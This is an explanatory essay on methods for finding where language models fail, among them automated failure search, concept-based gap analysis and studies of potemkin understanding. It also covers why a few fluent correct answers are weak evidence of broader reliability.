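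A language model describes each group. It receives a few typical failures, then some from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. These pairs help it describe where the failures stop. In one of the failure modes, a model designing a database for a public library created separate tables for authors but also stored the author in the table of books, so anyone correcting an author's name would have to change it in two places.

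Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, including Grok-4.1-fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-v3.2 and several small open models. They ran 100 rounds of search from each of five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), short Python programs (MBPP), everyday situations (HellaSwag) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Error rates on the generated questions ranged from 31% (OpenAI's small open model GPT-oss-20b, starting from SuperGLUE) to 90% (Llama-3.1-8B, starting from MBPP).

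The search also produced more clusters of failures than the static benchmarks did:

| Model | Clusters from static benchmarks | Average size | Clusters from ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 4 | 30.3 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 60.3 | 19 | 12.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114.0 | 11 | 13.6 |
| Ministral-14B | 6 | 25.0 | 18 | 10.6 |

For Llama, both methods put about 240 failures into clusters, so the 15 extra clusters don't come from having more failures. Some may arise because local search deliberately writes close variants of earlier questions, which are likely to form small, dense groups whether or not they share an interesting cause. The number of clusters also depends on the settings. Across the settings the researchers tried, pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting did so under 55–82% of them on average, depending on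 the model.

The share of failures that fitted no cluster was 31.7% for Grok-4.1-fast, 37% for Llama-3.1-8B and 50.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These failures have no known failure mode. Some may be the only example found so far of a real pattern, and others may be due to chance or a faulty question.

It is also unclear how much the search contributes, since GPT-5.2 might write difficult questions without it. Error rates rose with tree depth on four of the five benchmarks, which suggests that building on earlier questions helps. AutoDetect, an earlier automated method, reached error rates of 38–67% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 71–90% for ProbeLLM, but the methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the search.

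The search is cheap. Each question cost between 5 and 10 cents on average, so 500 questions would cost roughly $25 to $50.

### Retraining on the failures

Huang and colleagues also retrained two models on failures the search had found. They mixed the failed questions with some that the model had answered correctly, to preserve its existing abilities. The training rewarded answers that GPT-5.2 judged correct. Both models improved on a separate set of questions chosen for their high error rates. The gains grew until the training set reached 150–200 questions and then tailed off, possibly because the extra failures were too alike. Scores on ordinary benchmark questions stayed about the same.

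So a few failures may be enough for a targeted repair. But the test questions came from the same kind of search as the training questions, so the gains don't show that the models improved on failures the search had missed. The original model had also already answered most of the test questions wrongly. Because answers are sampled, it would probably get some of them right on a second attempt without any training, so a fair comparison has to include that second attempt.

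### Searching an encyclopedia for missing knowledge

*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to look for facts that models get wrong. Its collection of English Wikipedia pages has 28.8 million paragraphs, too many to test one by one. Its search method, stochastic error ascent, therefore works within a limit on the number of questions or the cost.

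1. Pick 40 paragraphs at random from 13 broad subject categories.
2. Have GPT-4o write 25 multiple-choice questions about each paragraph, including rewordings, so that one awkward phrase doesn't decide the result.
3. Mark a paragraph as a source of errors if the model gets more than half of its questions wrong.
4. For each marked paragraph, find the 50 most similar paragraphs in the collection. To save time, the program compares page summaries first and looks at paragraphs only on the closest pages.
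5. Pick 40 of these at random and test them in the same way.

The program repeats this until the budget runs out. It also records which paragraphs led to which. If the paragraphs from one source have an average error rate below 50%, the program stops using that source.

The tests covered eight models, including GPT-4o, o1-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Twenty rounds used 20,000 questions and cost from about $29 for GPT-4o-mini to $77 for DeepSeek-R1, which wrote nearly 20 million tokens of reasoning and answers. Song and colleagues compared the search with picking paragraphs at random on four models. The search raised the error rate over the rounds, while random picking barely changed it. This is good evidence that a model's factual errors lie close together.

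The paper also claims that the search found 40.7 times as many errors as an earlier method, Automated Capability Discovery, but that figure compares failed paragraphs with failed tasks, so it means little. In a comparison with another method, AutoBencher, using equal numbers of questions, the average error rate was 38% for the search and 30% for AutoBencher.

The researchers then gave the questions found for each model to the others, leaving out DeepSeek-R1 because of the cost. All six of the other models scored lower on DeepSeek-V3's questions than on their own. GPT-4o, for example, answered 60.3% of its own questions correctly and 56.2% of DeepSeek-V3's. The search therefore seems to have found facts that are hard for language models in general, at least as much as gaps specific to one model. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, since it may have failed to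 recall it.

### Finding failures and estimating how common they are

A company usually wants to know how often its model fails as well as where. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, try to answer both questions with one statistical model. (This is a Google DeepMind team, and a different Huang.) They write f(x) for the severity of the failure on prompt x, which in their experiments is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and p(x) for how common the prompt is. They then define two targets:

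- the average score, S = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx
- the failure region, the set of all x for which f(x) ≥ λ, where λ is the severity that counts as a failure

The average weights each prompt by how common it is, but a failing prompt that one user in a million would type belongs to the failure region just as much as one that people type every day.

ProEval uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untested prompt from the scores of related ones and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. It can learn which prompts are related from the results of other models, because prompts that the same models get wrong tend to be related. If no such results exist, it compares the text of the prompts.

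To estimate the average, the program picks the prompt that would most reduce uncertainty about it. To find failures, it considers only prompts that seem likely to fail and picks the one it is least sure about, which stops it from testing the same failure repeatedly.

ProEval's estimates can be very good when it has results from other models to learn from. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested on only 1% of each of nine benchmarks, ProEval's estimates of the average were off by 0.2 to 6.7 percentage points, compared with 4 to 11 points for random samples of the same size. But results from unlike models can make the estimates badly wrong, so the program gives no estimate if it finds fewer than three models that behave like the one under test.

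On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps to answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 17.3% of the time on prompts picked at random and 48% of the time on prompts picked by the search. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the figures were 7% and 30%.

The advantage was less consistent when Gemini 3 Pro wrote new questions. On maths, the failure rate was 7.3% without guidance and 20.7–31.3% when the generator was steered toward varied topics. On StrategyQA-style questions, the rates were similar, at 30.3% without guidance and 26–33% with it, although the unguided questions were much more alike.

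### Why a search's error rate isn't a failure rate in use

The 17.3% and 48% figures describe the same model and the same collection of questions, and differ only in how the questions were chosen. A search for failures should have a high error rate, and a better search would make the same model look worse.

Suppose 2% of the requests to the date assistant involve counting days across the end of February in a century year. If the assistant fails on 80% of these and on 1% of everything else, its failure rate in use is 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 2.6%. A search that finds the century-year failures and devotes three-quarters of its questions to such cases reports an error rate of 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 1%, or about 60%. Both figures are correct, but only the 2.6% measures how often customers get a wrong answer.

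Picking questions at random from a benchmark doesn't solve this. The 17.3% is an estimate for StrategyQA, and few users ask an assistant mainly StrategyQA questions. In ProEval's formula, p(x) would have to describe what users ask, which is best estimated from a random sample of their requests.

Search error rates are also unreliable for comparing models, because each model gets its own questions. In the ProbeLLM study, the average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of clusters fell from 16 to 5. These drops probably reflect progress, but they don't measure how much less often users get wrong answers. One of the clusters left for GPT-5.2, for example, was about hyperfine splitting in electron spin spectroscopy, which most users will never ask about.

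A search is still better than random sampling for finding a rare and serious fault. If the assistant miscounts in only one request in 5,000, a random sample of 200 requests will usually miss the fault, while a search may find it in an afternoon. The company can then check its records to see how often customers ask that sort of question.

### False failures

A reported failure may be the fault of the test. If the stored answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets marked down.

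Five human checkers found the stored answer correct for 93.6% of the ProbeLLM questions they examined and wrong or doubtful for the other 6.4%. Wrong stored answers at that rate can greatly inflate a strong model's failure count. Suppose 64 of 1,000 questions have wrong stored answers, and the model actually gets 5% of questions wrong. It fails about 47 of the 936 sound questions. It also answers about 61 of the 64 faulty ones correctly, but the program counts those as failures, so more than half of the reported failures are false. Error rates in the ProbeLLM study were far higher, with 31% the lowest in the main results. At that error rate, if 6.4% of questions had wrong stored answers, they could account for about a fifth of the failures.

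A search can multiply the effect of a wrong stored answer. When a model's correct answer is marked wrong, the search counts it as a failure found. The program may then request variants of the question, and the generator may repeat its mistake in each one, so the results would look like a failure mode.

Wrong stored answers may have inflated one of ProbeLLM's results. GPT-5.2 got 46% of the questions wrong when Llama-3.3-70B wrote them and 32% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 56% and 31%. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works with different generators. But Llama is the weaker generator, and it seems at least as likely that more of its stored answers were wrong.

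Wrong stored answers can also hide failures. The ProEval team checked 80 generated questions by hand and found that Gemini 3 Pro had answered eight of them wrongly. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer on five of the eight, so the program recorded successes. It gave a different wrong answer on two. On the remaining one, it gave the right answer through flawed reasoning and was marked wrong. The team concludes that its failure rates are, if anything, too low. This is reasonable when a strong model tests a weaker one from the same company, because the two may fail on many of the same questions, but eight questions are a small sample. The conclusion may well not hold when the generator is the weaker model.

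All 1,000 sampled questions passed the human check of stochastic error ascent, which looks better than either of these results. But the checkers only compared each answer with the paragraph GPT-4o had used to write the question. This wouldn't reveal an outdated paragraph, or a second option that was also correct for reasons given elsewhere.

Judges can also be wrong, although the human checkers in the ProbeLLM study agreed with GPT-5.2's verdict every time. The method is meant for questions with a definite answer, but many designs would be acceptable for the library database. The model's answer did have a real fault, but a judge that compares a design with a single stored solution could easily reject another design for a harmless difference.

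These errors matter most when a company retrains its model on the results. If the stored answer is wrong, training rewards the model for giving a wrong answer to a question it used to get right. A sample of the reported failures is therefore worth checking by hand before using them. This is more useful than checking a sample of all the questions, because the false failures are concentrated among the reported ones.

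### Reading concepts inside the model

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) uses existing benchmark questions instead of writing new ones. It breaks down a model's results by the concepts that are active inside the model as it processes each question.

As a language model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. A single activation rarely means anything recognisable. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to represent such a list as a mixture of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and to rebuild the list from them. Many of the features respond to one recognisable thing, such as palindromes or English football. Another language model then labels each feature. The labelled features make up the concept dictionary, which has more than 45,000 entries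 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The score for a concept is the model's average result on a benchmark, with extra weight for the questions in which the concept is most active:

χ(b, c) = Σ m(i) · s(c, i) / Σ s(c, i)

In this formula, b is the benchmark, c is the concept, m(i) is the model's score on question i (from 0 to 1), and s(c, i) is the concept's average activation across the question's tokens. Both sums run over every question in the benchmark. Suppose the palindrome concept has activations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in three questions, and the model gets only the last two right. Its score for palindromes is (0.3 + 0.1) / 1.0 = 0.4, although it answered two of the three questions correctly. The method averages these scores over every benchmark in which the concept appears, and classifies the concept as a model gap if the average is practically zero.

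The method can also show what benchmarks leave out. Ten benchmarks of facts, maths, reasoning and social bias never activated 314 of Llama's concepts, about 1% of the dictionary. These included explaining why the assistant needs more information, and classification under regulations. The model learned something about these concepts in training, but none of the ten benchmarks tests it on them. People writing probes can use the 314 concepts as a list of topics these benchmarks missed.

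The low scores are harder to interpret. Llama's worst concepts included the format of historical dates, cooking times, code that checks for palindromes, and politely turning down inappropriate requests. A low score means only that the model did badly on questions in which the concept was active. None of the ten benchmarks is designed to test refusals, so the low score for turning down requests doesn't show that Llama is bad at refusing. As Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge, a concept may also score badly because it tends to appear in harder questions.

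The scores changed little when the researchers left out a random fifth of the questions. When they analysed Llama's results with Gemma 2 2B's dictionary, they found similar themes but not the same individual concepts. All five models they tested were small and open, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Outsiders can't read the activations of most commercial models, so they would have to use another model's dictionary to analyse them.

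The method also can't detect anything outside the dictionary. If a model has learned nothing about a subject, no feature represents it, so the subject won't appear in the list of gaps.

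## What people infer from a few fluent conversations

Most people never run an automated search before they rely on a model. They try it for an afternoon, like the answers and start giving it work. Suppose a property manager asks the date assistant five questions about rent days and notice periods. All five answers are right and clearly explained, so she lets it work out when the firm's leases end. Her reasoning has three premises:

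1. The assistant answered these questions well.
2. A person who answers such questions well can usually answer related ones.
3. The assistant is like a person in this respect.

She concludes that it will answer related questions well.

The third premise usually goes unspoken, and it is the weakest. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review suggests why people overlook it. Chatbots converse fluently and call themselves "I", which encourages us to think of them as individuals, and we expect an individual's abilities to be consistent with one another. Some scholars instead compare language models to a library, and few people would assume that a library's other books are good because the first five they borrowed were.

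### Fluent language and correct answers

The first premise can also be false, because the manager may mistake a well-written answer for a correct one. "An invoice dated 31 January 2027 with 30 days to pay falls due on 1 March" is good English, but the correct date is 2 March.

Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish knowing the rules and patterns of a language (*formal linguistic competence*) from understanding language and using it in the world (*functional linguistic competence*). The two are easy to confuse. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) counts grammar, word forms and word meanings as formal. Functional competence also draws on abilities that may have little to do with language. Among these, *Large Language Models* (2023) lists formal reasoning, reasoning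 about intentions and keeping a situation in mind.

Mahowald and colleagues base the distinction on evidence that the human brain uses different mechanisms for the two. People with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, may struggle to form sentences but still compose music, solve logic puzzles and work out what others are thinking. This shows that thought can survive the loss of language, but it is not direct evidence for the worry about models, which is that they have language without thought. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) also objects that two abilities can use different parts of the brain without having developed separately, and that language may shape thinking in ways that tests of people with aphasia don't cover.

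The distinction is useful even if the brain is a poor guide to language models. In early 2023, Mahowald and colleagues judged models surprisingly good at the formal side and "spotty" at the functional side. Models have since become much better at reasoning, but their wrong answers are still fluent. People who don't know a subject often hesitate or misuse its vocabulary, which gives a listener some warning. If a model's right and wrong answers read equally well, readers can't tell them apart by the quality of the writing.

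The manager can settle the first premise by checking all five dates against a calendar. If they are all right, the other two premises determine whether she should expect the next answers to be right too.

### What people expect after one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. They call this the human generalization function. A person starts with a belief about how likely the model is to answer question x correctly, and may revise it after seeing the model's answer to a different question, x′. If the person then thinks a correct answer is likely enough, they use the model for x.

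On this account, a better model can have a lower success rate in use. In the paper's example, one model answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. A second model answers every question about arithmetic and multivariable calculus correctly, but none about single-variable calculus. Users may learn to give the first model only arithmetic, but conclude from trying the second that it can do all mathematics and give it all three kinds of question. If there are 100 questions of each kind, the first model gets 100 out of 100 right and the second gets 200 out of 300.

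The second user still gets 100 more right answers, along with 100 wrong ones. Whether this is a bad trade-off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. It probably is for medical advice, but not for suggestions the user would check anyway.

The researchers ran an online survey to find out how people generalize. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then change the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements. The questions came from 57 tasks in MMLU, a benchmark that covers academic and professional subjects, and 22 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark designed to be difficult for language models.

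When the researchers paired questions at random, most answers didn't change respondents' first estimates, so later rounds of the survey favoured pairs that seemed likely to change them. The changes were fairly predictable. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the earlier judgements and tested it on new ones. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, it correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right.

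Wrong answers seemed to matter more than right ones. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance that a wrong answer would change someone's belief about another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. One respondent explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". Judging ability by mistakes on easy questions is sensible with a person, but it can make people underrate a model. Someone who sees a model recommend walking to the car wash may decide that it can't write software either, and so not use it for a task it does well.

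The paper also gives examples of overconfidence, all involving Llama 2 70B. The model solved a puzzle about which positions three friends held in a soccer team after they swapped places. Respondents who saw a right answer to this puzzle became more confident about another with almost the same wording, which the model got wrong. In another case, it correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on but failed one about which of two actions was clearly wrong, stabbing someone or taking away a son's games for skipping school.

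### Does a better model mislead people more?

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well people's expectations matched their performance. The score for one question is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will answer correctly, and α is the weight on wrong answers. The researchers averaged this over many pairs of questions and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1. A user has to be α/(1 + α) confident before using the model, which is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99.

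| Model | 50% confidence needed | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best when users needed 50% confidence and worst when they needed 99%. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, but the evidence for a reversal is thin. At 99%, all eight scores were between 0.379 and 0.392, and they came from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. On a second measure in the paper's appendix, GPT-4 was still the best at 95% and came last only at 99%.

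All the scores are low, which is more striking than their order. At 99%, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so a score of about 0.38 means that people, on average, gave the model roughly a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly.

These beliefs about GPT-4 are estimates, though. The survey asked about unnamed models, and the researchers used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing a single answer from each real one. If BERT predicted no change, they left the estimate unchanged. Otherwise, they adjusted it using the average beliefs of respondents who had seen a right or a wrong answer. A regular user of GPT-4 would have seen hundreds of answers and might have learned some of its weak spots. People's expectations may also have changed since the survey.

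A smaller experiment in the same paper tests the second and third premises more directly. Respondents saw answers to school chemistry questions and short logic puzzles without knowing whether each came from a person or a model. Fifteen people supplied the human answers. Over 585 pairs of questions, respondents predicted people's answers better than models'. They were correct more often about people both when they were confident that the next answer would be right and when they expected it to be wrong. For models, respondents' confidence had no clear relationship to the accuracy of the answers.

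This is what we would expect if the second premise is roughly true and the third is false. The experiment covered only two subjects and a few people, so it can't establish this in general. But it does compare people with models, which few studies of this question do.

### Explaining a concept and using it

A more careful user might ask a model to explain a concept before relying on it, as a teacher would with a student. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a good explanation is much weaker evidence of understanding in a model. Their argument has six steps:

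1. A concept is a set of rules that sorts examples. The rules for a haiku, for instance, separate poems of three lines with five, seven and five syllables from all other poems.
2. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and each way leads to regular errors. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.
3. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that people have. The paper calls the smallest such group a *keystone set*. Anyone who answers all its questions correctly must understand the concept.
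4. This works for a model only if the model can't misunderstand the concept in ways that people don't.
5. Models do answer keystone questions correctly and then misuse the concept.
6. So exams written for people don't establish that a model understands what they test.

The researchers call this *potemkin understanding*, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but fails to produce a rhyme when it has to use the scheme. It also seems to recognise that its words don't rhyme.

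Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that tests such as the bar exam rest on the unstated assumption that the candidate hasn't memorized large parts of the internet.

Step 3 is doubtful even for people. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students can pass exams by memorizing definitions and standard problems. Mancoridis and colleagues' main experiment treats one correct definition as the whole keystone set, which they accept may be too little. They therefore simulated a stricter standard that also required models to classify some examples correctly. Models that met it did only modestly better on ten further examples.

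The argument also has to account for slips. In its formal version, understanding a concept means sorting every possible example correctly, so a single mistake counts as misunderstanding. But someone who understands haikus can miscount the syllables in one. If slips like that counted, no short exam could prove that a person understands anything, and if we excuse them in people, we should excuse them in models too. A model's answers are sampled, so some of its failures are probably slips. Step 5 therefore needs failures that are frequent, or of a kind that people who understand the concept don't make.

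### How often models misuse concepts they can define

The main experiment covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, wrote a definition of each, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- *Classifying*: decide whether a given text or situation is an example of the concept.
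- *Generating*: write an example that meets extra conditions, such as a sonnet about friendship that contains the word "gravity".
- *Editing*: change something so that it becomes an example or stops being one.

When the models had given a correct definition, their average failure scores were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The researchers doubled the error rate for classifying so that a score of 1 would represent guessing on a yes-or-no question. The models actually classified about 27% of examples wrongly. The other two scores are not doubled, so 40% of those attempts failed. The LessWrong post criticizes the doubling, with some justification, for making the table confusing, but it then halves all three columns, so its failure rates for generating and editing are half the real ones.

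Some of the tasks required more than understanding the concept. One was to make a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, where no player can do better without another doing worse. Many people who could define the term would get this wrong. Results also varied greatly between subjects. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generating task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of the generating or editing tasks on psychological biases.

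In other tasks, the correct answer was a matter of judgement. In the task on biases, models classified posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The answer key was the majority view of three psychologists. In one post, a young man worries because his girlfriend never lets him see her phone. Psychologists could reasonably disagree about whether his worry shows naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people have selfish motives.

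The researchers didn't give the same tasks to people. They argue that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, but they support this only with selected examples. The LessWrong writer also wanted a human comparison, but guesses that people would fail less often than the models did. He or she therefore accepts the results as some evidence that models generalize badly, which seems fair. The experiment shows that a correct definition from these models doesn't guarantee correct use, but it is much less certain that this gap is unique to models.

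### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might misuse a concept because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or because it has no consistent idea of it. To distinguish the two, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, each model then judged whether its own text was an example. The incoherence score is twice the share of mismatches, so guessing would score 1.

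The average score was 0.22, meaning 11% of the judgements didn't match. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, but none of the other seven scored above 0.19. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored only 0.04 and 0.03. The paper's conclusion that models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept therefore fits two models well but hardly fits some of the others.

Unusually, DeepSeek-R1 failed more than half of its editing tasks but nearly always agreed with its own examples. It may have applied a consistent but mistaken version of some concepts. It may also have written simple textbook examples that were easy to recognise afterwards.

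A second automatic test starts from an MMLU question that a model has answered correctly. The model writes five new questions on the same concept, answers them, and adds a subtle error to a copy of each answer. The same model then grades all the answers. It should accept the originals and reject the altered ones, and any other grade counts as a potemkin. On average, 31% of the grades were unexpected. The paper doubles this rate and reports 0.62.

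The table gives all these results as plain percentages, with the doubled scores halved.

| Model | Wrong classifications | Failed generating tasks | Failed editing tasks | Mismatches on own examples | Unexpected grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% | 25% |
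| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% | 43% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% | 41% |
| o1-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 8% | 33% |
| o3-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 1.5% | 33% |

### Is the "lower bound" a lower bound?

The paper calls the last column, when doubled, a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. If the model rejects its own answer, either the answer was wrong or the model misunderstood the concept when it graded. If it accepts a wrong answer, it has also misunderstood, but the test doesn't count the error, so the true rate could only be higher.

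This holds only if every unexpected grade comes from misunderstanding the concept, but there are other possible causes. A question the model wrote may be ambiguous and have two defensible answers. The "subtle error" may be harmless, in which case the model is right to accept the altered answer. The grading instructions also require all of an answer, including the reasoning, to be completely correct, so the model could reject a good answer over a detail.

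More recent work suggests that models may grade strictly. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, gave five models thousands of definitions from an international standard, along with versions that a program had spoiled by removing a phrase or replacing key words. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to look for faults, or even invent them, and rejected many correct definitions. The researchers had expected the opposite, that the models would easily recognise the correct definitions and miss the spoiled ones. The fifth model, Claude Opus 4.6, was often too lenient.

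Strictness might also explain a pattern that puzzled the LessWrong writer. The reasoning models agreed with their own examples more often than similar models without reasoning, but they did no better in the grading test. For example, DeepSeek-R1 gave more unexpected grades than DeepSeek-V3. A model that reasons at length before grading has more chances to find something to object to. Ejaz and colleagues report that reasoning didn't consistently help their models either, and sometimes seemed to make them overthink.

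The test also mixes answering errors with grading errors. Suppose a model answers 15% of questions wrongly and, independently, misgrades 15% of answers. It will then reject about 26% of its own answers (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.85 × 0.15), although only 15% of them are wrong. The paper's example is a grading error. Asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, Claude correctly answered "third cousins" and then failed to agree with its answer.

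The 31% figure is therefore best read as how often something went wrong between writing the question and grading the answer. It isn't a lower limit on how often these models misunderstand a concept, let alone on how often they answer questions wrongly.

### The same gap in other tests

Other researchers have found gaps between stating a rule and applying it, including in much newer models. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro problems set in worlds with altered physical laws. In one world, quantities decay exponentially every second. In the typical failure, a model correctly named this rule and then calculated the answer with a formula from ordinary physics. A physics student might well make the same mistake out of habit, so this is better evidence that the gap exists than that no human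 would have it.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what someone knows with how well they predict or judge what that person does. For example, a model might correctly say that a shopper doesn't know the milk in a sealed carton is sour, and then predict that she will put it back on the shelf. On one benchmark, a version of Llama recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the questions about behaviour correctly. The gap between the two scores ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. It narrowed somewhat when the researchers changed how they asked, which suggests that the models had the relevant knowledge but didn't always use it.

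In *CORE* (2025), when a model got a maths exercise wrong, the researchers asked it to describe the concept involved. Its description was accurate in most cases. A tester who began with the description would have expected the model to get the exercise right.

Models that reason before answering may narrow the gap. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that such models did better than most others on tests about other people's beliefs and knowledge. Their advantage was largest on a benchmark that gives credit only when a model answers every question of a given type correctly.

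A model that can define a concept but applies it unreliably could still have learned a lot about it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets these failures beside evidence that models can learn a good deal about concepts from text alone. For instance, models trained only on text represent colour words in an arrangement that resembles human colour perception.

*ConceptARC at Scale* shows more clearly how well one success predicts others. In each task of this 2026 study, a model had to work out the rule that changes a few example grids and apply it to ten new ones. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest overall accuracy, 63.5%. It solved at least one grid in 93% of tasks but all ten in only 23%. So when it solved at least one grid, it solved all ten only about a quarter of the time.

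A single success was still some evidence that the model could solve the other grids in the same task. If it had an independent 63.5% chance on every grid, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of tasks. Instead, its successes were concentrated in certain tasks, as they would be if it had fully worked out some rules and not others.

### Errors on easy questions

People also expect anyone who can do something difficult to manage the easy version. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this expectation on several families of language models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024). Questions that people find easy were generally easier for the models too, so the expectation has some basis. But even larger models with more training in following instructions had no range of easy questions that users could trust them to answer correctly.

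The title is easy to misread, because a model can get better at every level of difficulty and still have no safe level. If it goes from 90% to 97% on easy questions, users see fewer errors, but they may also stop checking. A bookkeeper who carefully reviews a model's tax calculations but accepts its additions without checking will miss an error in an addition. Errors on easy questions could then do more harm than before, even though they are rarer.

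These models are now old, and the result may not hold as strongly for newer ones. But the car-wash results show that some strong models released in 2026 still failed questions that most people get right.

### What success in one area does predict

You can infer something about a model's other answers from its good ones. Models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so a model that beats another at maths will usually beat it at science and law too. This is partly because making models larger and training them more tends to improve them at many things at once. Even the potemkin experiment shows a trace of the pattern. Across its seven models, failure rates for classifying have a correlation of about 0.83 with those for generating and about 0.28 with those for editing, though seven models are too few to put much weight on either figure.

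But a correlation like this compares models with each other, while a user wants to know which questions one model will get wrong. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on maths, and 55%, 70% and 85% on law. The correlation is perfect, and a law firm could reasonably use the maths scores to choose the third model. That model still gets 15% of the law questions wrong, and its maths score doesn't help the firm predict which ones.

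Holes can also be too small to affect a score much. If questions about century years make up 1% of a benchmark, a model that fails all of them loses at most one percentage point. A hole in a subject the benchmark leaves out doesn't affect the score at all. Nezhurina and Jitsev report severe failures to generalize in models that score highly on standard benchmarks.

How well a good score predicts a model's performance on new questions depends on how similar they are to the ones it was tested on. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on others from the same exam. They object to inferring from the exam score that the model can do the different tasks that a person who passed could do.

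Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review illustrates the difference with an example. A 2018 paper described a neural network that was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones in photographs. The network relied partly on whether the picture included a ruler, since rulers were common in photographs of malignant lesions. Such a network would keep doing well on photographs from the same collection, but could fail in a clinic that photographs every lesion with a ruler.

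The property manager's five correct answers are therefore reasonable evidence that the assistant can handle similar questions about rent days and notice periods, but much weaker evidence that it can handle a 99-year lease ending in 2100. Before trusting the assistant with such leases, she could ask it about several whose end dates she has already worked out.

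## How much reliability a set of good answers can establish

However many good answers the property manager collects, she can't prove that the assistant has no holes. Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of computer science, wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can reveal bugs in a program but can never prove that it has none. According to the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Dijkstra knew that this wasn't always true. If a function accepts only a limited number of inputs, a programmer can try them all. For example, a programmer could test a date calculator on every date within 10,000 years of today, about 7.3 million of them, and be sure of those answers.

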